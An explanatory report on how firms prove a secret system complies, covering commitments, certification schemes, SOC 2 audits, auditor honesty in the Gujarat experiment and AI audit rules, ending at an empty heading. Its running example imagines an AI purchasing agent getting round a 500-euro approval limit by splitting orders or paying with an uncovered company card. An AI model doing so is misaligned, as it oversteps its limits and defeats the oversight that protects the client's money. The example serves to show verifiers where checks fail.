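# Selective disclosure and property attestation: showing that a regulated system complies without revealing its internals

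## The problem: proving a claim about a system that stays secret

Selective disclosure and property attestation are ways for a firm to show that a system meets a requirement without revealing the system's internals. A lender may have to show a regulator that its scoring software ignores an applicant's race. A company that sells a machine-learning model may have to show a buyer that the training data represent the population the model will serve. The regulator and the buyer do not know how these systems work and have to act on what they learn from the firms. Some methods are old, such as a certificate from an outside inspector. Others are recent, such as the zero-knowledge proof, which proves cryptographically that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data.

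The prover is the party that makes the claim, and the verifier is the party that must decide whether to believe it. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) use these terms in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, where the prover has trained a model, the verifier is a regulator or a prospective buyer, and the claim concerns, for instance, the proportion of women in the training data. They point out that the law or the data's commercial value may prevent the prover from simply handing over the data.

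### Why the internals stay secret

Secrecy usually rests on one of four grounds: trade secrets, security, personal data, or a test that loses its value once people know it. A lender that published its underwriting formula would give it to competitors. A payment firm that published the exact rules of its fraud filter would show thieves which transfers it would miss. A hospital that trained a diagnostic model on patient records usually has no legal right to publish them. If a tax authority listed the signs of evasion it looks for, evaders would soon avoid those signs. The lender and tax authority examples come from *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law-review article by computer scientists and lawyers that treats such secrecy as often legitimate.

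They also argue that publishing everything would settle less than people expect. Most people cannot read source code, and experts often fail to predict from the code what a program will do. Programmers hold an annual contest in writing code that misbehaves but passes a colleague's inspection. In machine learning, the code shows only the training method, because the decision rule is learned from the data. Someone who understands the published rule still cannot tell whether the firm applied it in her case. If the operator updates the system often, the rule may also be obsolete before anyone finishes analysing it.

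Still, secrecy weakens the verifier's tests. An examiner who can see the code can choose test cases that would not occur to an outsider, and Kroll and colleagues rank outside testing alone as the least powerful of the available methods. Any method that keeps the internals from the verifier must compensate, usually by letting someone or something else examine them.

### A purchasing agent with a spending limit

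The running example from here on is an invented company that uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools, to buy supplies. The agent reads requests from staff, compares suppliers' offers, places orders and pays. It must never pay more than 500 euros without recorded human approval. A client whose money the agent spends wants to know that the agent stays within this limit.

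The company will not show the client the model or the prompts, which are the written instructions the model receives. The prompts contain the prices at which the agent stops haggling, and a supplier who learned them would have no reason to offer less. They also contain the instructions for when to refuse, and a fraudster who knew their wording could draft an invoice to get around them. So the client has to rely on a claim about a system it cannot inspect.

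### Property, evidence, assessor and scope

A property is a statement about a system that can be true or false. For example, "The agent never pays more than 500 euros without recorded human approval" is a property, but "The agent is safe" is not, unless someone specifies what would make it false. A requirement comes from a law, a contract or a customer, and a property restates it in a form that someone can check.

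When a system is secret, it matters a good deal whether a property describes what the system does or how it is built. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts two standards for a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter. The 500-euro rule is a performance property, and a verifier can understand it without knowing how the agent is built. "The agent runs approval module 2.1" is a design property. It is easier to check, but it is useful only to a verifier who has reason to think that module 2.1 works.

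Evidence is whatever supports the claim that the property holds, such as a test report, an auditor's findings, a payment log or a signed message from a chip. An assessor is an outside body that examines a system and reports to others, such as an auditor, a test laboratory or a certification body. An attestation is a statement, signed by someone or something accountable for it, that a system has a property. NIST's glossary entry *Scope Of Attestation* defines an attestation's scope as the range or characteristics of the objects it covers. For software, the scope specifies versions, components, uses and dates. If an assessor vouches for version 3 of the purchasing agent, paying in euros, until the end of June, the client has learned nothing about version 4.

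### What "attestation" means to two professions

People who certify products and people who secure computers both use the word "attestation", for different things.

The older usage comes from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that products, processes and organisations meet stated requirements. The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines the field's vocabulary and classifies the work by who does it. A first party provides the product, a second party has an interest in using it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A consultant who audits a firm on its behalf is still doing first-party work if the firm controls that work.

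Carnahan and Phelps describe attestation as the last of three steps. First, someone tests, inspects or audits the product against the requirement. Someone then reviews the evidence and decides whether it shows that the product meets the requirement. The attestation is issued only after that decision, so a test report alone is not an attestation. It is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the manufacturer issues it, and a certification if an independent organisation does. In a certification, the assessor's document is called a certificate and covers a stated scope and period. The purchasing company could itself declare that its agent respects the limit, or it could pay a certification body to examine the agent and certify that it does.

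In computer security, attestation begins with a machine reporting on itself. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describe the usual arrangement. A protected component in a device takes measurements of the device's software and signs them with a key that it holds. A checking service compares the signed measurements with known good values and issues a result, and a third party, say a bank's server, uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. They liken one version of this to a passport: the citizen shows a birth certificate to the passport office once, and border officers afterwards rely on the passport. (Their "verifier" is the checking service, which corresponds to the passport office. The verifier as defined above is the border officer, whom they call the relying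 party.)

The two statements differ in how much judgement they contain. When a certification body states that a product meets a requirement, someone there has decided that it does. A signed measurement only identifies the software. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan suggests thinking of the chip's message as a certificate "that something came from software with a certain hash". Someone must still establish that software with that hash stops payments above 500 euros. Below, "attestation" on its own has the broad meaning given earlier, and "hardware attestation" means a statement about the code a chip is running, signed by a key inside that chip.

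### Two meanings of "selective disclosure"

In digital credentials, selective disclosure lets the holder of a set of facts signed by an issuer show some of them and hide the rest, while the recipient can still check the issuer's signature. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, specifies one such format, which became an internet standard in November 2025. With it, a person could prove her age from a signed identity document without showing her address.

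In this report, "selective disclosure" always means revealing only the facts a verifier needs, in a form the verifier can check. Economists also use the phrase for a seller revealing favourable facts and withholding unfavourable ones, which is called cherry-picking here. A company can use selective disclosure to cherry-pick. If an assessor signs ten test results for the purchasing agent and the format lets the company show any nine, the company can leave out the failure, and every signature the client checks will be genuine. The client has to prevent this by knowing which facts to insist on.

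### Hashes and commitments

Nearly every method uses two simple cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in the agent's prompt gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find two files that share a hash. The company can therefore give the client a hash that identifies the prompt without showing the prompt itself.

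A bare hash is vulnerable to guessing. Suppose the company publishes the hash of the price at which its agent stops haggling. A supplier can hash every whole number up to 100,000 in well under a second and see which one matches.

A commitment closes this gap. The company picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the secret text *m*, and publishes the hash of the two together:

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

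The supplier cannot test a guess at *m* without *r*, so *c* hides *m*. If a dispute arises, the company can open the commitment by giving *r* and *m* to a court, which recomputes the hash and compares it with *c*. The company cannot substitute a more presentable prompt, because finding a different text that produces the same *c* is infeasible. *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?*, from the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, compares a commitment to a sealed envelope that stays 32 characters long however much data goes in.

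A commitment fixes which prompt later claims are about and when the company chose it. It does not show that the prompt is good or that the agent runs on it. Kroll and colleagues include commitments among the tools an authority can use to show, without revealing its decision rule, that it fixed the rule before it knew whose cases it would decide.

### Four questions to put to any method

*Does the property capture the requirement?* Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A buyer wants to know that the pot is electrically safe, but the standard covers only the cord, so the pot can pass and still have a dangerous heating element. The property for the purchasing agent has similar gaps. The agent could split a 900-euro order into two payments of 450 euros, or obtain one recorded approval in January for "all toner" and spend 5,000 euros under it, and the property as worded would still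 hold. Cryptography can't close these gaps, because a proof shows only that the property holds as worded.

*Is the evidence sound?* Evidence can mislead by accident or because the prover has tampered with it. Duddu and colleagues require a good method to accept few false claims, even when the prover cheats. Their own quick check infers facts about the training data from the finished model. When they cap false acceptances for this check, they set the limit at 5%, so one non-compliant prover in twenty may still pass. Kroll and colleagues explain that testing a program on some inputs reveals little about its behaviour on others, even those that differ only slightly, and that by Rice's theorem no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. It can still be possible to prove this for a particular program, especially if its designers planned for that. Kroll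 and colleagues also warn that a log is an ordinary file that an operator can rewrite, which matters for the word "recorded" in the 500-euro rule.

*Is the system examined the one in use?* An inspection generally supports conclusions only about the items inspected or the batch they came from, according to Carnahan and Phelps. Birkholz and colleagues similarly require evidence about a machine to be recent and bound to the device in question, because otherwise a compromised device could present a healthy one's measurements as its own. The company in the example can alter its agent by editing a sentence in the prompt, which takes a minute and leaves no outward sign. A system can also behave differently because someone is examining it. Volkswagen designed engine software to defeat emissions tests, so its cars emitted less pollution in the laboratory than on the road.

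A note to the definition of attestation in ISO/IEC 17000 says that the assurance does not by itself amount to a contractual or other legal guarantee. Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces the note in its glossary page *Attestation*. An attestation therefore carries weight only if the signer would lose something by attesting falsely, through liability, fines, or damage to a reputation it needs. For this reason Carnahan and Phelps reserve the supplier's own declaration for cases where the risk is low, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can get bad products off the market. AI developers commonly describe their models in "model cards", short documents on training, intended use and test scores. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) observe that readers of these cards have to trust the developer, and they propose having hardware sign the facts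 instead. A chip has nothing to lose, so the people behind it must have something to lose if the attestation is false. The design still relies on the chip's manufacturer, who certifies the signing keys, and on outside certifiers for facts that no computation can establish, such as where the training data came from.

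## Third-party certification: an assessor sees the internals so that others need not

The traditional way to prove a claim about a secret system is to let one trusted outsider look at it. The company that runs the purchasing agent would show its prompts, code and payment logs to an assessor in confidence, and the client would rely on the assessor's certificate.

### From application to expiry

Certification bodies follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Its stages, listed in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012*, run from application through evaluation, review and decision to surveillance and, if necessary, withdrawal. The European Union has written these stages into law for the cybersecurity of hardware and software products. Its scheme, the EUCC, has applied since February 2025 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets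 out in detail how a certificate is issued.

The process starts from a public requirement, which for the EUCC is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The applicant then writes a security target, which states which parts of the product it wants examined, which threats they should withstand and which requirements they meet. If the purchasing company applied, it would therefore decide what its certificate covered, and the client would have no say.

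Next, the applicant gives its evidence, including source code where necessary, to two organisations that must both protect it from disclosure. The first, a test laboratory, examines the product, tries to break it and writes a technical report. The second, a certification body, checks the report against the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. Under a similar rule in ISO/IEC 17065, as the US accreditation body ANAB explains, whoever reviews an evaluation must not have taken part in it. This keeps the decision away from engineers who have spent months with the applicant's staff.

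The public sees much less than the laboratory. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the certificate and a certification report. Since late December 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) has also required it to publish the security target. The laboratory's technical report is not on the list of documents to publish.

The applicant may remove proprietary technical information, such as how its product blocks a payment, from the public version of the security target. It may shorten the description of the design and the reasoning behind the requirements. But it may not cut the assumptions, threats, security objectives or any of the security requirements, and it must list every security function. For example, if the full version assumes that nobody shares passwords, the public version must include that assumption. The certification body has to make sure that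 the two versions agree. These rules allow selective disclosure and make cherry-picking harder.

A certificate normally lasts for up to five years. During that time, the holder may advertise it only for the stated scope and must sell only products "strictly identical" to the one examined. National authorities check at least 4% of certificates each year, chosen by risk. If they chose 4% at random, about four in five certificates would run for five years without a check, since 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82. When a certification body finds that a product no longer conforms, the holder has at most 30 days to propose a remedy. The body can also suspend or withdraw the certificate. A suspended certificate formally remains valid, but the holder must stop advertising it and tell its buyers about the suspension.

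### Common Criteria: what a level means

Applicants write their own security targets, so two certificates for similar products can cover quite different things. A protection profile reduces this problem by setting out the security requirements for a category of products, such as payment terminals or passport chips. Consumer groups or technical communities can write one to express what they need. A buyer can then ask for products certified against the profile and compare them.

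The security target usually also specifies an evaluation assurance level. The Common Criteria Portal's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) defines seven, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the assessor examined the product more thoroughly, but not necessarily that the product has more security features.

| Level | What the assessor examines, on top of the level below | Attacks considered |
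|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product as sold, its manuals and a description of its interfaces | Publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | A basic design description and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | A fuller design description and the controls that protect development | Basic |
| EAL4 | The design of each module and the source code of the security functions | Enhanced basic |
| EAL5 | A design description in a semi-formal notation | Moderate |
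| EAL6 | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | A formally verified design | High |

The assessor does not have to see source code at levels below EAL4. According to the standard, EAL4 is also the highest level likely to be affordable for an existing product. The EUCC replaces the seven levels with two, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how thoroughly the laboratory searches for vulnerabilities. "Substantial" requires the same search as EAL1 to EAL3, so a product can earn that label without anyone outside the company reading its source code.

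In July 2025 the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List* included 1,794 products with current certificates. About half (902) were at EAL4 or above. The largest category was smart cards and related chips, with 708 products. These are well suited to certification because they are small, do a fixed job and rarely change.

Governments accept foreign assessors' work only up to a set assurance level. Under the international arrangement described in the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, that level is EAL2, or EAL4 if the product meets a jointly developed protection profile. Without such a profile, a French EAL5 certificate counts as EAL2 in Japan.

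Products certified at high levels can still have serious flaws. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) cite ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail, vulnerabilities that let attackers recover private keys from such products. They add that it is hard to find out which certified products a known flaw affects, because the relevant facts are scattered through unstructured documents. They trained software to match certificates with entries in the US national vulnerability database.

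A certificate also doesn't cover the environment in which the product operates. Under the general part of the standard (Common Criteria Portal, 2022), evaluators assume that this environment is correct. If the purchasing agent's security target stated the assumption that only managers can enter approvals, no assessor would check whether other employees know a manager's password.

### FIPS 140-3: certificates for one component

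The US and Canadian governments run a scheme for validating cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect keys. A laboratory tests the module against the FIPS 140-3 standard. It then sends its documents to NIST and a Canadian agency for review, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*. A validated module stays on the active list for five years. The validation covers only the module, so a product can contain a validated module and still send some of its data unencrypted.

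Review has been slow. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reported a government waiting time of 728 days in May 2024. There appears to be no current official average, but NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) gives the date each module entered its current stage. On 24 November 2026 it listed 182 modules, compared with 236 in September 2025 (Lawlor, 2025). Of the twelve waiting for review, eight had joined that stage within the previous four weeks, which suggests that the queue has become shorter. The other four, all from the chipmaker SK hynix, had been there since 2025. Modules that finished earlier in the year still took a long time. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one from Intel spent at least 341 days in the process, up to May 2026, including 250 days before review began.

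### SOC 2 and SOC 3: certifying how a firm works

A client of an online service may care less about the product's design than about how the firm runs it day to day. Accountants examine this under SOC 2, a reporting format from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion, not a certificate from a certification body, but it serves the same purpose as a certificate for a client who cannot look inside the firm.

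According to the Journal of Accountancy, management describes the system in the report and signs an assertion that the description is fair and the firm's controls are suitably designed. A control is a procedure or safeguard, such as a rule that a manager must approve large payments. An independent accountant then gives an opinion on the same points. The controls concern one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

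The accounting firm Moss Adams describes two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the description and design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked in operation. For the purchasing agent, a Type 1 report could confirm that the payment system is set up to hold any payment above 500 euros until a manager approves it. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might sample 60 such payments from the past six months and check whether a manager approved each one.

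A Type 2 report is much better evidence for the 500-euro rule, but it is still evidence from a sample. Suppose that 5% of the large payments had no approval. An accountant who drew 60 of them at random would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding nothing wrong, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05. The property is that no large payment ever goes through without approval, but a clean sample of this size supports only the claim that roughly 95% or more were approved. The report also doesn't cover payments made after the period ended.

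The accountant sees the firm's procedures and records. According to Moss Adams, the report goes only to management, current and prospective customers, those customers' accountants, and regulators. In a Type 2 report these readers see each test and its result, so a customer can learn that, say, two of the 60 payments lacked an approval and decide whether that matters.

Everyone else gets only a SOC 3 report, which the firm may publish. Accountants usually prepare it from the same examination. PBMares' *SOC 3 Reports* describes it as a summary that keeps the auditor's opinion and management's assertion but leaves out the detailed tables of tests. Readers therefore have to accept the accountant's judgement that any exceptions were not serious enough to change the opinion.

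Neither report necessarily covers the property a client has in mind, because the firm and its accountant decide at the start which of the five subjects apply. If the purchasing company chose security and availability, its report could be entirely favourable even if no one tested whether the agent's payments were properly authorised, a question that belongs mainly under processing integrity.

### Slot machines: checking that the approved program is the one in use

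A casino would profit from secretly changing a slot machine's odds, and a player would be unlikely to notice. Gambling regulators therefore want to know how the machine's program works and whether the machine on the floor is running that program.

The rules are public. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, from Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, forbids a machine to alter its functions based on its actual hold percentage, the share of bets it has kept so far. For example, the machine may not worsen the odds after a jackpot to recover the money. An examiner with the source code can check whether a machine complies, which a player could not do by playing.

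So the manufacturer sends the code to a laboratory. The private test laboratory GLI lists the items it requires in *submit new software*, including the complete source code, the payout calculations, the layout of the reels and a way to test the random number generator. Some places then also require approval from a public authority. Under the Virginia Administrative Code, a slot machine needs both a certificate from an independent laboratory and written approval from the state. Nevada's rules also provide for a field test before final approval.

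The laboratory or the regulator records a hash of the approved program. GLI's *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023) explains that an inspector can later compute the hash of the software in a machine on the casino floor and compare it with the recorded one. If they match, the machine contains the program that the laboratory certified. The inspector doesn't need to see the source code or know how the game works. GLI calls the check cumbersome and time-consuming when there are many machines to test.

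The check depends on the hash function and on how the inspector computes the hash. The Washington State Gambling Commission's *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads* names SHA-1 and MD5 as the functions used for approved software. Researchers have broken both by producing pairs of different files with the same hash. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare an honest program and a rigged one with the same hash before submitting the honest one, although a pair that matches under both functions is harder to make. The commission's checking tool also supports SHA-256, for which nobody has produced such a pair. The inspector must also compute the hash with trusted equipment, because a rigged program could report the approved hash instead of its own.

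Players see the published rules and the game on the screen. Approval does not mean that the odds are good, because a machine can meet every rule and still keep more of their money than the one next to it.

Of the schemes described here, casino inspection most directly checks whether the system examined is the system in use, because an inspector compares the program now on the machine with the approved one. The EUCC relies largely on the holder's promise to sell identical products, backed by spot checks, and SOC 2 covers a past period. The purchasing company's client could make the same comparison for the agent's prompt and approval software if it could get a reliable reading from the server they run on, but that is much harder than getting one from a slot machine.

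### How scope can make a true certificate misleading

In Nevada, the regulator decides which software the rules for approved programs cover. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2023) defines a "control program" as any software that affects the result of a wager by determining win or loss. The definition expressly includes the payment of winnings and the random number generator, so a manufacturer cannot exclude the generator by describing its product differently. It leaves out graphics and sound, unless players need them to understand the game.

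An applicant under the Common Criteria has more freedom to choose what is examined, which may be a whole product or part of one. The standard's only caution is against misrepresenting the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole. One example on the Common Criteria Portal of what can be examined is a database application without the remote client software that normally goes with it. A buyer who hears that the database is certified may well assume that the certificate covers the program her staff use to log in, but the certificate would still be true if that program stored their passwords unprotected.

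Microsoft obtained Common Criteria certificates for several versions of Windows and continued to issue security patches for those same versions. The encyclopedia article *Common Criteria* explains that this can happen because a vendor may restrict the analysis to certain security features and make assumptions about the operating environment and the strength of the attacks. The certificates were evidence only about those features under those assumptions, not about whether Windows as a whole had serious flaws when connected to the internet and configured however its owner chose.

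The purchasing company could end up with a misleading certificate without lying. Suppose its security target covers approval module 2.1, which holds every payment order above 500 euros until a manager approves it. The target excludes the language model, the prompts and the agent's other tools, and rests on the assumption that all payments pass through the module. The laboratory tests the module for weeks and finds no fault. However, the agent can also order from suppliers' websites with a stored company card, and card payments do not pass through the module. The agent could then spend 2,000 euros of the client's money without a manager's approval, even though the module works as certified.

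A client who read the security target might have noticed the problem, because the public version has to state the assumption that all payments pass through the module. The EU's amended rules also require the certification report to describe threats that the examined functions do not counter, if these seem relevant to a potential user. The European Commission lets the certification body, which writes the report, decide what is relevant, but a body that has examined only the module may not know about the card.

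The client is safer defining the scope before the examination begins. It could require the assessor to certify an outcome, that no payment above 500 euros leaves its account without a recorded approval, and to examine everything that can move money from that account. This would cost more, because the assessor would have to examine the card, the bank connection and the agent's other tools as well as the module.

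## Whether the assessor tells the truth: payment, choice and liability

A client who relies on a certificate or an audit report has to trust the assessor instead of the firm. But in most of the schemes described above, the firm chooses the assessor and pays the fee.

Suppose the purchasing company asks two accounting firms for a quote. One wants access to every account the agent can spend from and says it will report each missing approval. The other charges half as much and promises to finish within a week. If the client can't tell the two reports apart, the company has a reason to hire the cheaper firm. Assessors know this and want to be hired again next year. They can please the company without lying outright, for instance by drawing their sample from a quiet month or accepting an excuse they would normally check.

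To find out how often assessors slant their reports, someone without the same incentives has to examine the same thing again. Researchers have rarely been able to do this on a large scale, but four economists did it with factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the plant and the regulator.

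The system already had safeguards. Each audit team needed four members with relevant science or engineering degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Because the fee was so low, many auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

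The study covered all 473 plants subject to private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240, the control group, under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
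- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but did not know which readings the colleges would repeat.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

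For each pollutant, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check and divided it by the standard deviation of the back-checks, which measures how widely they vary. This put different pollutants on one scale. They then averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, and used the mean of the two averages as the accuracy score. An auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks scored zero.

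To find out how honest the old system was, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of control plants near the end of the second year. The auditors of these plants had not been told that anyone might check their work.

The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is essentially soot and dust from the boiler. The back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. If plants had been saving money by cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-check readings would have clustered there too, and they did not. An auditor who makes up a reading has a good reason to put it just below the limit, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean.

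| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors reported compliance than back-checks did | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. The same audit firms were more honest when they had less to gain from leniency, so the change was not simply a result of better auditors taking over the plants in the new system. Nine firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that it reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system.

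Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey of emissions at 408 plants put their average pollution 0.21 standard deviations below that of control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained above the limit. An honest report put these plants at the greatest risk, since the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants that exceed the limit by a wide margin.

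This result is less certain than the one about honesty. Several control plants had extremely high readings, which account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show which part of the reform made auditors more honest, because random assignment, payment from a central fund, the higher fee and the back-checks all began together at the same plants. The bonus for accuracy came a year later. The pollution auditors reported at those plants then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But every plant in the new system entered the bonus scheme at the same time, so anything else that changed for them then could also explain the rise.

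Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that the parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. An auditor who received less than the cost of the measurements would lose money by taking them. The researchers also caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

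Still, the client in the running example could copy much of the design. It could choose the accountant itself and pay a fixed fee. If the accountant checks 60 large payments for a recorded approval, the client could have a second accountant recheck 12 of them at random. That would be cheap, because two honest examiners would reach the same answer from a payment record, as they would from a sample of waste water. The opinion that the approval module is "suitably designed" would be harder to recheck, because two honest accountants might disagree about it.

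### PIP: the assessor that never tested the product

Several hundred thousand women received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer. To sell them in the European Union, PIP needed approval from a notified body, an assessor that a national government designates but the manufacturer chooses and pays. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company. PIP obtained approval for implants filled with medical-grade silicone gel, then filled many of those it sold with cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a French court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

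TÜV Rheinland examined the design file and PIP's quality system (its procedures for making and checking the implants). It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It did not test the implants or inspect the company's business records. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved gel.

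Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2017 in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages from a notified body that failed in its duties.

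National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed the patient's claim later in 2017. In 2020, however, it held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, in a case brought by a health insurer that wanted TÜV Rheinland to pay for its members' follow-up operations. In France, the Paris court of appeal ruled in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and was liable to some of the women who had sued it. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it as well.

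An assessor can miss a fraud without lying. TÜV Rheinland based its certificate on documents and on visits that PIP could prepare for, so an honest assessor could have issued it while the factory was using the wrong silicone. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices as part of it. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, these visits are useful because the firm can't prepare for them.

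The liability rulings affect how carefully assessors work. An assessor with no duty to look at invoices saves money by not looking, and a competitor that does look has to charge more. A court that makes a negligent assessor pay damages gives assessors a reason to do the extra work, but this takes a long time. The Paris ruling came eleven years after the fraud was exposed.

### Delve: an accusation about SOC 2 reports

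Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a firm's controls. In 2026, critics alleged that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports for its customers were nearly identical. This count is not a finding by a court or regulator. Delve denied wrongdoing and said that independent auditors issue the reports and are responsible for the opinions in them.

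Even if the count is right, it would not prove that nobody did the audits, because SOC 2 reports follow a set format and companies that use the same software to set up their controls will describe them in similar words. Identical test results would be harder to explain, because companies differ in how many employees left last year or how many accounts they forgot to close. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the auditors' working papers, which show what they tested and when.

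A customer who receives one such report can't make this comparison. The report may look thorough, and the similarities appear only when someone compares hundreds of reports. A professional body or regulator that collected all of an auditor's reports could run this check routinely, at little cost and without seeing any company's internals. In Gujarat, where every audit report already goes to one regulator, the clustering of readings just below the limit was visible in the same way.

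### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six of the companies that build the most capable AI models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their controls work.

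The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The published deadlines don't include a date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before that auditor has examined anything.

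The main objection comes from auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord calls for independent assessments but does not define who is qualified to conduct them, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls to judge whether they work, and agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work.

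Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assessments, as the article discloses. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, calls for rules, arguing partly that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Such rules could bring both auditors' firms business by keeping competitors out. That is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, such as the Gujarat study. The plants there could choose any certified auditor, and competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements.

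But the same study suggests that qualifications would not be enough. Gujarat's auditors had the right degrees and valid certificates but still reported false readings. Most of Desai's proposals would leave the developer free to choose the auditor and set the fee. The independent review of assessors' work comes closest to a back-check, if the reviewers retest the system rather than just read the auditor's file.

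A defender of the accord could reply that it is too early for a strict definition. Few people know how to test the most capable models, and some of them work in small research groups that no accreditation body has examined, so a rule written around accounting firms might exclude them. Desai accepts part of this point, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. But this is a better reason to keep qualifications flexible than to say nothing about conflicts of interest, because a research group can disclose who pays it as easily as an accounting firm can.

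### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

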